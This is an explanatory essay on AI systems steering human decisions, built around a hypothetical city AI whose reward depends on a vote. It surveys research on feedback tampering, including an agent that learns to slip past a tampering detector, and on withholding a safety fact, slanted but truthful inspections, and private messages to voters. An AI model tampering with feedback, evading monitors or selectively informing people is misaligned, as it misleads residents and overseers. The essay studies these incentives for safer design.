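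Farquhar and colleagues rely on a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. An experiment cannot identify the effect if the action changes something, such as the road, that then affects the result both along a path the designers keep and along one they cut. This problem doesn't arise for effects within a single step, and designers can calculate other effects in a simulation, where they can assume how the two versions of events are related.

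A recommender has millions of users to learn from, but an electorate that votes once produces a single result, given what the AI actually did. So the city's figure of 0.5 must come from polls, past votes and judgement, and it may be wrong.

A wrong probability for the vote's outcome can lead the AI to make worse choices, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to influence the vote as long as the AI's actions can't change that probability. Suppose that before the vote the AI can buy either asphalt, worth 2 extra points under a road mandate, or stone, worth 1 extra point under a flood mandate. If the probability of a road mandate is set at 0.5, the AI buys asphalt, which is worth 1 point on average against 0.5 for stone. If the true probability is 0.2, it should have bought stone, worth 0.8 against 0.4 for asphalt. The city has wasted some money, but the AI still has no reason to send leaflets.

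A model that learns from data can go wrong in a worse way. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, describe a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger one who wields a flashy, expensive mace. The new player loses, overrates the mace and buys it. To prevent this, the designers tell the matching algorithm to predict purchases as if players' opinions of the weapons hadn't changed. But players who see the mace in action also learn how to use one. In the algorithm's data, the two changes always occur together, so it may predict purchases from players' skill with a mace instead of their opinion of it, and go on promoting the mace as it would have without the designers' instruction.

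In the city, leaflets might increase both support for roads and the number of potholes that residents report. An AI that held only opinions fixed could predict the mandate from the reports and conclude that leaflets still make the mandate more likely. The city can avoid this by holding the probability of the mandate itself fixed. But the AI could make the same mistake about what happens after the mandate. If every past campaign for roads came before a bigger roads budget, it might conclude that leaflets raise budgets directly.

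### Separating an action from its feedback

Several other methods also try to keep an agent from profiting by its influence. In decoupled approval, people give feedback on an action other than the one the agent has just taken. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, have the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, *k*. If the action it carried out corrupts the feedback by an amount *c*, the agent receives

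$$\tilde d=\delta(s,k)+c$$

where δ is the honest rating in situation *s*. The corruption raises the rating of whatever the agent happened to ask about, so on average it doesn't make tampering look better than anything else.

The test took place in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in the room represents the feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks.

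| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty when a detector spots tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Rated on the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on feedback it can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalised agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which often escaped the detector. The agent rated on its own actions didn't seek out the blocks, but it used them when they were on its way. (The last two rows of approval-trained agents used one learning method, policy gradients. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.)

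The proof assumes that corruption affects every rating equally. A leaflet that only put residents in a good mood would fit that assumption. One that praised smooth roads would raise the ratings of road projects but not levees, so an AI trained on those ratings would still learn to favour roads. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings, and note that it fails for actions that specifically raise their own ratings. Their supervisor must also foresee an action's long-term results well enough to rate it in advance.

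*MONA* (2025) likewise combines approval with short-sighted training. By the path test, its agent has a control incentive over the current step's state, reward and approval, but not over later steps. Such an AI would have no reason to influence next year's vote, though it might still try to win over the person who approves its work today.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves learners between copies of an environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. They tested it on a game in which an agent can give up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step. A short-sighted agent should refuse, but selection among a population often produced agents that accepted. Swapping reduced the acceptance rate to close to the level without selection, although agents in small populations with very frequent selection still accepted up to 20% of the time.

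Swapping learners between environments didn't work well in Farquhar and colleagues' version of the news simulation. It slowed both learning and the drift in users' interests at first, but later made the recommenders more accurate and increased the drift. They also point out that learners eventually return to the same environment, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. Twenty cities could rotate their AIs before each vote, so that if an AI campaigned for roads in one city, its successor would get the easy job. But if one company trained all 20 on their combined score, each would gain from the others' campaigns.

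### Limiting the effect itself

Krueger and colleagues distinguish an AI with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because people should remain free to change their minds when they hear good arguments. A path-specific AI has no incentive either to change opinion or to keep it the same. Other designs limit how much the AI may change opinion, whether or not the change is intended.

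*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers a strict limit, under which the AI maximises people's reward as they judge it at the time, but their preferences must evolve exactly as they would if the AI did nothing. In most of the paper's examples, only doing nothing satisfies this limit. A city's AI could hardly repave a street, because residents might notice the change and vote differently.

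The rule could even make an AI manage opinion more actively. If the AI's work was so good that it won votes for roads, the AI could get back within the limit by sending out leaflets against them. A path-specific AI would have no reason to send those leaflets.

Kanwal and Tran propose a looser limit, an influence budget. At each time *t*, Δ(*t*) measures the distance between people's average preferences under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy. The designers set a total budget *B* and a maximum distance δ<sub>max</sub>:

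$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B,\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for all }t$$

The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an AI tutor it could be a human tutor, and for the city's AI it could be a clerk who answers the same questions. Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of both limits.

A budget reduces what an AI can gain from steering but still leaves it an incentive to steer. With an even forecast, an allowance of one point on the margin is worth up to 0.9 points of reward to a standard agent, which would use all of it for roads if the campaign reduced its reward by less than that. The formula also favours late campaigns, because a one-point shift that lasts ten weeks uses ten times as much of the total budget as the same shift in the final week, though both benefit the AI equally. Because the formula compares averages,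 an AI could push half the city towards roads and the other half towards levees without using any of its budget.

The greatest difficulty is measuring the AI's influence on the vote. Suppose the city split its 90,000 voters into two random halves and let the AI talk to only one half. Chance differences between the halves would make the estimate of the AI's effect on the margin uncertain by about 1.3 points either way, so the city couldn't reliably detect a one-point breach. The city can count messages far more accurately than changes of mind, so a workable budget would probably limit how many unrequested messages the AI sends and to whom. A standard agent would send its permitted messages to the residents most likely to switch to roads, whereas a path-specific AI would have no reason to single them out.

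## Drawing the deciding panel at random and late

An AI allowed to send only a limited number of messages will send them to the residents most likely to change the result. To make this harder, a city could replace its citywide vote with a panel drawn by lot on the day of the decision, and let the panel's majority choose between roads and flood protection. The AI wouldn't know whom to approach before the draw, and would have little time to approach them afterwards.

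### Jurors drawn on the day of the trial

The courts of ancient Athens worked this way. In *The Athenian Constitution*, Aristotle describes how would-be jurors arrived with tickets. Officials shook the tickets in chests and used black and white dice to decide who would serve. Each successful juror then drew a lettered counter that assigned him to a court, so that nobody could "collect the jurors of his choice into any particular court". He also carried a staff in that court's colour, which would give him away if he entered another.

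Lots also matched magistrates to courts and decided which jurors would run the water clock and count the votes. The man who hung up the tickets during the draw was chosen by lot too, to guard against tampering by a permanent ticket-hanger. Most courts had 500 jurors, and the most important cases had 1,500. The jurors heard timed speeches and then voted in secret. A litigant who wanted to bribe a majority in advance would have had to bribe a large share of everyone who might turn up.

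The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argued for sortition, the choice of officials by lot, in *Against Elections* (2014). As *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise* explains, he thinks that elections work only if voters can hold their representatives to account, and that most voters know too little about policy to do so. Rich and powerful interests can then capture the representatives. Lawmakers chosen by lot don't have to fund campaigns or seek re-election.

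Boston Review's *Lottocracy* replies that interest groups could also capture lawmakers chosen by lot, for instance by promising them good jobs afterwards, and that Guerrero's safeguards against this might work just as well for elected lawmakers. His lawmakers would serve for three years, which gives lobbyists plenty of time to influence them. Equality by Lot's *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024) expects them to face offers of money, tickets, investment tips and jobs for their relatives. Athenian jurors decided soon after they were drawn, a protection that Guerrero's lawmakers would lack.

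### Committees that select themselves in secret

The cryptocurrency Algorand uses late selection to protect a network of computers. Its users keep a shared record of payments, and small committees of users approve each new block. *Algorand* (Chen and Micali, 2016) assumes an attacker who can instantly take over any user, but fewer than a third of them in total. That attacker could still take over a whole committee if its members were known in advance.

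Users therefore find out privately whether they are on the committee. At each step *s* of round *r*, user *i* signs the two numbers and a public random seed, *Q*, with a secret key. A function *H* turns the signature into what is effectively a random number between 0 and 1. The user is on the committee if

$$H(\text{sig}_i(r,s,Q))\le p$$

where *p* sets the committee's expected size. Nobody else can produce the signature, but anyone can check it once the user reveals it, so committee members send it with their votes as proof that they belong. The attacker now knows who they are, but can't call back a vote that has already gone out. The next step has a new committee, so taking over the old one achieves nothing.

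The seed must also be beyond the attacker's control. If it depended on the latest payments, an attacker could try different payments until the draw favoured them. Chen and Micali warn that someone who controlled one user in a thousand could then choose the leader who proposes each block. A city's lottery has the same weakness if the AI can secretly repeat the draw. Suppose half of all possible panels would choose roads, and the AI can predict how each panel would vote. With up to ten draws, it would find a panel that favoured roads with a probability of 1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.999. Using a lottery machine in a public hall would prevent secret repeats.

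In a later paper, also called *Algorand*, Gilad, Hemo and colleagues list the assumptions on which Algorand's security depends. Honest users must hold more than two-thirds of the money, run software without bugs and be able to get most of their messages through on time. The attacker may corrupt chosen users, but not a large number who together hold much of the money. Honest users must also destroy each one-time signing key after using it, because an attacker who later took over a user could otherwise sign a conflicting vote. *Another Look at ALGORAND* (2019) objects that expecting most individual users to be honest in this sense is unrealistic.

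The limit on mass corruption matters most for a city. Algorand's proof covers an attacker who targets individuals, but not one who wins over much of the population, as a persuasive AI might. Secret selection also works only if members keep the secret. A resident who learned she was on the panel might ask the city's AI how to vote. She could also use her proof of membership to show a briber she had a vote to sell.

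### Twenty converts among 100,000 residents

Suppose the panel has 101 members, each equally likely to favour roads or flood protection. If the AI knows who they are and can convert 20 flood protection supporters to roads, roads loses only if fewer than 31 members favoured it at first, which happens less than once in 10,000 draws.

Now suppose the AI has to convert its 20 people before the city draws the panel from 100,000 residents. The expected number of converts on the panel is

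$$20\times\frac{101}{100{,}000}\approx0.02$$

About 98% of panels will contain no converts. Even when one convert gets a seat, the conversion changes the result only if the other 100 members split evenly, which they do about 8% of the time. The chance of a road mandate rises from 0.5 to just under 0.502. The AI's expected score rises by about 0.01 points, compared with 4.5 if it had known the members.

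The result depends on when the city draws the panel. If it drew the panel in January for a decision in June, the AI's task would be much easier than with a citywide vote, because 20 converts can control a panel of 101 but hardly affect an electorate of 100,000.

Late selection gives much less protection if the AI can persuade people on a large scale. For example, it might persuade 2,000 residents to support roads, raising support from 50% to 52%.

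| Who decides | Chance of a road mandate at 50% support | At 52% support | Gain in the AI's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 101 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| Panel of 1,001 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| All 100,000 residents | 0.50 | Almost 1 | 4.5 |

These figures assume that support starts at exactly 50%. If the forecast margin is uncertain by 4 points, as in the earlier examples, the chances at the higher level of support become 0.65, 0.78 and 0.84, and the process is still riggable.

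Late selection makes steering harder, because converting 2,000 residents before the draw has only the same expected effect as converting two members of a known panel of 101. But the AI can still choose the 2,000 residents who are easiest to persuade, since they are as likely as anyone else to get a seat. If a conversation switches one person in 20, as in the Canadian election experiment, the AI would have to talk to 40% of the city. A human organisation would need a huge campaign to do that, but an AI that residents already use might not.

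The smaller panel responds less to the AI only because its decision depends more on chance. If 52% of residents want flood protection, a panel of 101 will still choose roads about 34% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 about 10% of the time. Shrinking the panel to limit the AI's influence also limits the influence of public opinion.

### Between the draw and the vote

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents recommend policies, usually spend a long time learning from experts and deliberating. A panel that has to decide on the day of the draw can't do that. Athenian jurors could judge a case after a few speeches, but comparing a levee with a resurfacing programme may require flood maps, budgets and several days of questions.

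Each extra day also gives the AI more time to approach the members. At the Canadian rate of persuasion, an AI that talked to all 101 members after the draw would switch about five votes and raise the chance of a road mandate to 0.84. To have the same effect before the draw, it would have to talk to all 100,000 residents.

The AI could offer favours as well as arguments, for instance by resurfacing a member's street first. Equality by Lot suggests that a secret ballot would discourage bribery, because a briber couldn't check how anyone voted. Secrecy would help less if the discussions were public, since lobbyists could reward members for what they said.

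A city could divide the work between two panels. The first would study the question for months and publish the best case for each option. The second, drawn on the final morning, would hear both cases and vote that evening. The AI could still try to influence what the first panel wrote, but it couldn't approach the deciding members individually. The second panel's members would know less than members of a long assembly, so this design is better for choosing between two worked-out plans than for coming up with new ideas.

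Short notice also affects who can attend. Even with ordinary notice, some groups drop out more than others, as *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) found across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. A parent without childcare or a nurse on shift can't free up a day at short notice. So the city would probably have to ask in advance who could be available and draw the panel from those people.

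### Volunteers and quotas

Drawing the panel from volunteers makes the group that the AI has to influence much smaller. If 1,000 residents volunteer and the AI learns their names, converting 20 of them will put two converts on the panel on average. That raises the chance of a road mandate to 0.66, the same as converting 2,000 people would if the panel were drawn from the whole city. The city should therefore keep the list of volunteers secret. It should also keep the AI out of recruitment, because the AI could encourage road supporters to volunteer.

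Assembly organisers already invite a random sample of the population, and an algorithm picks a panel from those who accept, with quotas for characteristics such as age and education. The quotas correct for groups that volunteer less often, but people can improve their chance of selection by lying about these characteristics.

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy. The panel reserves two seats for people less concerned about climate change, to match their 20% share of the population, but only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth is one of 96 people competing for eight seats, so her chance is about 8%. If she claims to be less concerned, she is one of five people competing for two seats, and her chance rises to 40%. If she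 gets in, the more concerned side has nine seats instead of eight. Any algorithm that fills the quotas from such a pool has to give the rarer group better odds, so none can remove the incentive to lie.

Some algorithms make lying more rewarding than others. Leximin, which many organisers use, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on. Suppose half the panel must drive to work and half must live by the river. Most volunteers are drivers who live elsewhere. There are also some riverside drivers and some non-drivers from elsewhere, but no riverside non-drivers. A panel that meets both quotas needs one riverside non-driver for each driver from elsewhere, so the largest group of volunteers has no chance of a seat.

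If one of these drivers pretends to be a riverside non-driver, the others can get seats, but only on panels that include the impostor. Leximin therefore puts the impostor on every panel. Flanigan and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the pool is. An AI that helped residents fill in the application form could suggest this lie only to road supporters.

In tests on data from eight real assemblies, Leximin remained easy to manipulate even when the researchers enlarged the pool by copying it several times. Claiming the most under-represented value of every characteristic was often enough. An algorithm that minimises the highest chance of selection resisted manipulation much better, but it gave at least one volunteer in every pool no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks. If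 *q* is the list of volunteers' chances, it minimises

$$\frac{\max(q)}{\operatorname{avg}(q)}+\gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{avg}(q)}{\min(q)}$$

The first term penalises very high chances, the second penalises very low ones, and γ sets the balance between them. On real data, Goldilocks was nearly as fair as the fairest algorithm and nearly as resistant to manipulation as the most resistant one.

Late selection also requires an unpredictable draw. Leximin and Goldilocks, as organisers usually run them, choose from only a few of the panels that would meet the quotas, and Leximin tends to give some volunteers a very high chance of selection. An AI that knew the pool and the algorithm could work out whom to approach before the draw. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) instead make every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. They prove that, under certain assumptions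 about the pool, their method resists misreporting as well as any algorithm can. It produced a panel within 20 minutes for 78 of 86 real lotteries, but it gave volunteers less equal chances than Leximin or Goldilocks did.

No algorithm can correct for a characteristic that the quotas leave out. In simulations for *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), quotas for demographic groups and parties didn't reliably produce panels with the right level of concern about the issue, but a quota for concern itself did. So if the AI had filled the pool with road supporters, the city would need a quota for opinions about roads, and volunteers can easily lie about their opinions.

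### Residents who are not drawn

With 101 seats for 100,000 residents, about one resident in 990 gets a vote. The philosopher Lachlan Umbers defends universal suffrage and majority rule against such schemes in *Against Lottocracy* (2018; abstract on Equality by Lot, 2019). Residents who aren't drawn have no say, though supporters of sortition can answer that a fair lottery gives everyone the same chance of being drawn. A draw from volunteers doesn't give everyone an equal chance. A city might reasonably use a late panel to choose between two programmes that an elected council has already approved, and keep larger decisions for a full vote.

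*Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise* also objects that Guerrero leaves open who would choose the experts. This matters more for a panel that sits for one day, because its members have little time to check what they hear. If the city's AI gave the briefing, it could reach all 101 members at once without knowing any of their names.

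## When the AI must also inform the voters

A panel that decides in one day relies on others for its facts, and the city's AI may be the only source. Suppose the AI finds a crack in a levee while resurfacing a riverside road. Telling residents would lower the chance of a road mandate from 0.5 to 0.2, while keeping quiet would let the vote go ahead as though the levee were sound. A standard agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 points from silence and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 from a warning, so it gains 2.7 points by withholding the fact, even if it sends no leaflets.

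Designs that stop an AI from steering the vote can also make it keep quiet. A path-specific AI whose default is silence gains nothing by either hiding the crack or reporting it, so it won't write a report that takes even 0.1 points' worth of effort. An AI that follows the vote as it would have gone without its messages has a worse problem. If residents learn about the crack from the AI and vote for flood protection, it will still resurface the roads, because they would have chosen roads if it hadn't told them.

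*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* has the same bias. It measures influence against what people would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, so a warning about the crack counts as influence but silence never does.

### Convicting 60% of defendants without lying

Requiring the AI to tell the truth isn't enough to stop it from steering the voters' decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow show why in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the facts and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to question and which tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full results.

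Without an investigation the judge always acquits, and after a thorough one she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. If *g* is an incriminating result, then

$$P(\text{guilty}\mid g)=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times\frac37}=\frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.5$$

The judge is just willing to convict at a 50% probability of guilt, so she convicts 60% of defendants. She knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she still convicts.

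Bayes' rule requires her beliefs after the investigation to average 30%, but it doesn't limit how they spread around that average. In 40% of cases the prosecutor leaves her certain of innocence, which loses him nothing because she would have acquitted anyway. In the other 60% he makes her just confident enough to convict.

The city's AI could do the same with an inspection. Suppose residents want roads if the levees are sound and flood protection if they aren't, and they think there is a 30% chance that the levees are sound. The AI chooses how strict the inspection will be and publishes the result.

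| Inspection | Chance of a road mandate | Residents choose the right job | AI's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70% | 1 |
| Thorough | 0.3 | 100% | 3.7 |
| Lenient: passes three in seven unsound levees | 0.6 | 70% | 6.4 |

The AI's announcement that the levees passed the inspection is always true. Yet residents choose no better than they would without an inspection, and half of the road mandates leave the city with unsound levees.

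If residents had started out 60% sure that the levees were sound, they would have chosen roads anyway, and the AI's best plan would have been to inspect nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a sender generally gains from providing information only when the audience wouldn't already do what the sender wants. An AI that stops talking about the levees may therefore be steering the decision as deliberately as one that talks about them often.

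The model assumes that the sender commits to an investigation and can't hide the result. Although this requires the sender to be honest about what it finds, Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with the same rational audience would gain it more. Real residents don't apply Bayes' rule so carefully, so a persuasive AI could achieve more than 6.4 with them.

### Setting voters against one another

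With several voters, honest information can leave all of them worse off. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, give an example with three voters and a politician who wants a proposal to pass. Suppose the voters are three districts and the proposal is a road programme that will help only one of them, though nobody knows which. That district gains 1.1 and the other two lose 1 each, while rejecting the programme leaves everyone at 0.

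| What the voters learn | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | Rejected 3–0 |
| The programme will help A | 1.1 | −1 | −1 | Rejected 2–1 |
| The programme won't help C | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1 | Approved 2–1 |

The politician commissions a study that names one district the programme won't help. The other two now have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they vote for it. The programme passes whichever district the study names, and before the study each district can expect to lose 0.3.

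Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, the politician's study never leaves a majority of voters better off than no study would. It can leave a majority worse off, whereas the prosecutor's trick left the judge no worse off than before. This harm is possible even if all the voters would agree once they knew the truth, because partial information can create disagreements that full information would remove.

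A stricter voting rule helps, because the politician then has to convince more people at once. Under unanimity no voter ends up worse off than without the study, and in the example the programme never passes. If voters would reject a proposal without the study, and they agree on which facts favour it, a majority of them do at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority. However, good proposals may fail under a stricter rule. The city would also need to treat one job as the default, and a supermajority rule only protects against an AI that wants to change from that default. If flood protection needed 60% of the vote and the AI preferred roads, the rule would make it easier for the AI to get roads.

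Voters might instead announce that they will reject any proposal that comes without full information. Alonso and Câmara doubt they would keep to this. Once strong but incomplete evidence arrived, a majority would want to approve the proposal, and the minority would struggle to prove in court that the study was incomplete.

It also matters whether all voters receive the same message. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2025) studies large electorates in which each voter already has a little information of her own. Without a persuader, the majority chooses as it would if everyone knew the truth, and a public announcement doesn't change that. But a sender who coordinates private messages to voters can produce any result.

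The sender usually tells every voter the truth. Occasionally it sends nearly everyone an empty message and a few people the opposite of the truth. A voter who asks when her vote would matter concludes that the race must be close, so most people must have received the empty message, and her own message probably means the opposite of what it appears to. Few real voters reason this way, but Heese and Lauermann find that the method can still work when a large share of them don't. Engineers and opponents can check public statements, which is a simpler reason for the city to prefer them to private messages, such as an AI's individual answers to thousands of residents.

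### True answers and chosen facts

Yachbes and Tardos (2026) work out how much someone in the residents' position could learn from an AI that wanted them to believe something. In their paper, *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, a person has to judge a list of yes-or-no facts, and the AI wants as many "yes" judgments as possible. The AI knows all the facts and commits to the reporting scheme that serves it best.

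Suppose residents judge whether each of 20 streets needs resurfacing. If the condition of one street reveals nothing about the others, the AI's report doesn't make residents' judgments more accurate on average. If the streets' conditions are related, the report may help, but it can prevent at most half of the mistakes residents would otherwise make. Residents who would have judged 14 streets correctly could therefore judge at most 17 correctly. These limits apply to an AI that doesn't care at all whether residents are right.

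Even if every claim is checked for accuracy, the AI still chooses which claims to make. In AI debate, a proposed method of supervision, two AI systems argue before a judge who couldn't settle the question alone. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually lead the judge to the correct verdict by many routes. It can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order, and so convey something the debate wasn't about. For example, an AI that correctly persuaded a panel that a levee was sound could use a pothole to illustrate every step of its argument. Holland and colleagues suggest having the opposing debater look for small biases that persist over many rounds. Their result is for a mathematical model of debate, so it is unknown how well this would work on examples like the pothole.

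### Influence that every set of preferences approves

If honesty is too weak a test, a city could judge the AI's influence by its results. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proposes a test called unambiguous desirability. A policy π passes if every state of mind that people could end up in, θ, rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

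Here *EU*<sub>θ</sub> is a policy's expected total reward as scored by a person in state of mind θ. The paper then discards any passing policy if another passing policy scores higher for some θ and at least as high for the rest. The AI may change people's minds only where the result is acceptable by both their old and new standards.

This is so strict that leaving Bob alone is the only policy that passes, because his original self objects to conspiracy theories. The result is less comfortable for the cracked levee. Suppose the AI repairs roads if it keeps quiet about the crack and builds levees if it reports it, and that people who want one job get no value from the other.

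| Policy | Score by residents who want roads | Score by residents who want flood protection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet, repair roads | 10 | 0 |
| Report the crack, build levees | 0 | 1 |
| No AI at all | 0 | 0 |

If inaction means that the AI works but keeps quiet, the safety report fails the test, because residents who want roads would lose 10 points. If inaction means that the city has no AI, the report passes, but so does a propaganda campaign for roads that takes no effort, since it scores 10 and 0.

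The trouble arises partly because the paper defines a state of mind to include beliefs as well as preferences. Some residents want roads only because they don't know about the crack, and under the test their ignorance can stop them from being informed. A city could instead ask how those residents would score each policy if they knew the levee's condition. The paper leaves designers to decide what belongs to the mind and what belongs to the outside world. That decision is easy for a crack but harder for a claim such as "levees are good value", where somebody would have to decide what counts as knowing the facts.

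If inaction is the only option that passes, the paper suggests asking whether to build the system at all. This advice is reasonable for Bob's recommender system, but less helpful to a city whose AI has already detected the crack.

### Comparing an AI with a deliberative poll

*DeliberationBench* tests the process of influence rather than its result. It compares how opinions change after conversations with a model with how they change in a deliberative poll. If they move in the same direction, that is some evidence that the model's influence is acceptable, and nobody has to agree beforehand on which opinions are right.

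The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, climate policy, voting and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, while the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers instructed the models to discuss rather than persuade.

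About 44% of those who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, the average shifts were broadly in the same direction as the shifts in the polls, and the link was statistically significant for both the chatbot questions and the other political questions. The travel conversations showed no such link. The six models had similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

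The AI conversations only partly matched the original polls. In the polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but after the AI conversations it hardly changed. Opinions as a whole also became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, whereas deliberation had brought them closer together. The researchers suggest that the models may have given people the answers they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

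The researchers also note that experts still choose the material for a deliberative poll, that all the participants were American, and that old polls go out of date as facts change. A model might inform people better than a poll did, and the mismatch would then unfairly lower its score. The researchers advise against training models to score well on the benchmark, since a model could produce the same shifts by quite different means.

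An average over many issues is the wrong measure for the city, because an AI could match the polls on taxes, voting and 62 other proposals and still steer residents on the one issue that decides its own job. *DeliberationBench* recommends looking closely at any mismatch that benefits the company behind the model, and the city could do the same for mismatches that favour the easy job. But the city would first need a deliberative poll on roads and levees. If it had one, publishing the results might be better than using them to grade the AI.

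### Fixing the disclosure rule in advance

Real prosecutors have a similar duty to report, since the US Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* that they must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow use this rule to justify assuming that the prosecutor in their model hides nothing, yet he still gets 60% of defendants convicted. A duty to publish results is therefore not enough if the AI chooses what to investigate.

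Medical research comes closer to what the city needs. Major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Likewise, the clerk could publish a list of inspections and the standard for passing each one before anybody knows the results. The AI would carry out all of them and release every result to everyone at the same time.

The AI might help to write the list if it didn't yet know which job would be easy. Suppose each job is equally likely to turn out to be the easy one, and a disclosure rule leads to a road mandate with probability *q*. The AI then expects

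$$\tfrac12\,[10q+(1-q)]+\tfrac12\,[q+10(1-q)]=5.5$$

whatever *q* is. It has nothing to gain from a slanted rule, and a small reward for accuracy would be enough to make it prefer an informative one.

This works only if the facts the AI will disclose don't also determine which job is easy. Unsound levees are probably harder to fix than sound ones, so an AI could propose a lenient inspection, expecting flood protection to be the hard job whenever the leniency changed the result. The city would be safer writing the rule itself, with advice from engineers.

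Publishing everything creates another problem, since few people will read 400 inspection reports. Whoever writes the two-page summary has the freedom that Holland and colleagues describe. The list should therefore also fix the summary's format and the order of its contents.

### Informers with no stake, or with opposing ones

A separate AI whose reward doesn't depend on the mandate could write the summary. The city's AI must not choose this informer. Alonso and Câmara show that a politician who can freely pick an endorser does as well as one who designs the study. The politician's best choice is somebody who favours the proposal less than the politician does but more than the voters do, and residents could easily mistake such a person for a neutral expert. The informer also needs its own access to the levees, because even an honest summary would be selective if the city's AI chose the data.

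Several biased informers might serve residents as well as a neutral one. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults medical AIs. Each AI aims to help patients recover but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every drug company has an AI in the market, the biases cancel out on average. More generally, the result requires some weighted mixture of the informers' goals to be close to the user's own.

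In the city, two informers could both earn points for how well the decision turned out. One would also earn a bonus if roads won, and the other an equal bonus if flood protection won. One of the two jobs always wins, so the average bonus is the same either way, and the average of the two scores ranks the jobs as residents would. Collina and colleagues prove that once each informer has settled on its best strategy given the others', the user does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned informer. One version of the proof requires that an aligned informer could have led her to the best choice. Another doesn't require this, but she must test all the informers and then rely on the one that serves her best.

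Two copies of the city's AI with opposite preferences would not meet the condition. If one scored 10 for roads and 1 for floods, and the other the reverse, no mixture of their scores would depend on whether the levees were sound. Each informer's scores have to depend at least a little on whether residents are right. The informers also mustn't collude, which may be hard to guarantee if one company built them all.

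Adding informers can even leave voters with less information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that if disclosing verifiable facts is costly, each informer may disclose less because it expects the others to disclose more, and the voters can be worse off. The city could avoid this by paying for the inspections itself.

### Making information part of the default

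The city could define the baseline for a path-specific or counterfactual AI as carrying out the registered inspections and publishing the results, rather than as silence. The imagined voters would then know about the crack, and an AI that followed their choice would no longer resurface roads on behalf of people who hadn't heard about it.

This doesn't by itself get the report published. A path-specific AI assumes the vote will go as it would after the report, whether or not it sends one, so it would still skip the report to save 0.1 points. The city would have to reward publication directly or have the inspection data go straight to the clerk. A counterfactual AI has somewhat more reason to publish, because an informed vote helps it learn its goal, but that reason disappears if it can already predict the result.

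No list covers everything, and the crack might be in a culvert that nobody thought to inspect. If the AI had to tell residents anything likely to change their votes, it would have to predict how each fact would affect them, which is the skill it would need to steer the vote. It would be better for the AI to report every unexpected hazard to an engineer outside the project, who would decide what to announce. The AI could still overwhelm the engineer with trivial hazards, but one expert with time to check is harder to mislead this way than a city of voters.

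### Silence or a duty to inform

The case for strict non-influence is that an AI can steer a vote with little dishonesty. A lenient inspection or a true statement about one district can be enough, and auditors can't easily detect what an AI chose not to look for. Residents also have other sources, including engineers, newspapers and rival campaigns. If the AI says nothing about the vote, no single voice in the debate reaches everybody.

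Supporters of a duty to inform can reply that staying silent about the crack changes the result of the vote as surely as a warning would. The residents own the levee and would be the ones flooded if it failed. A rule against all influence would also prohibit much of what makes AI useful, since beneficial influence may be the main purpose of some systems, such as tutors.

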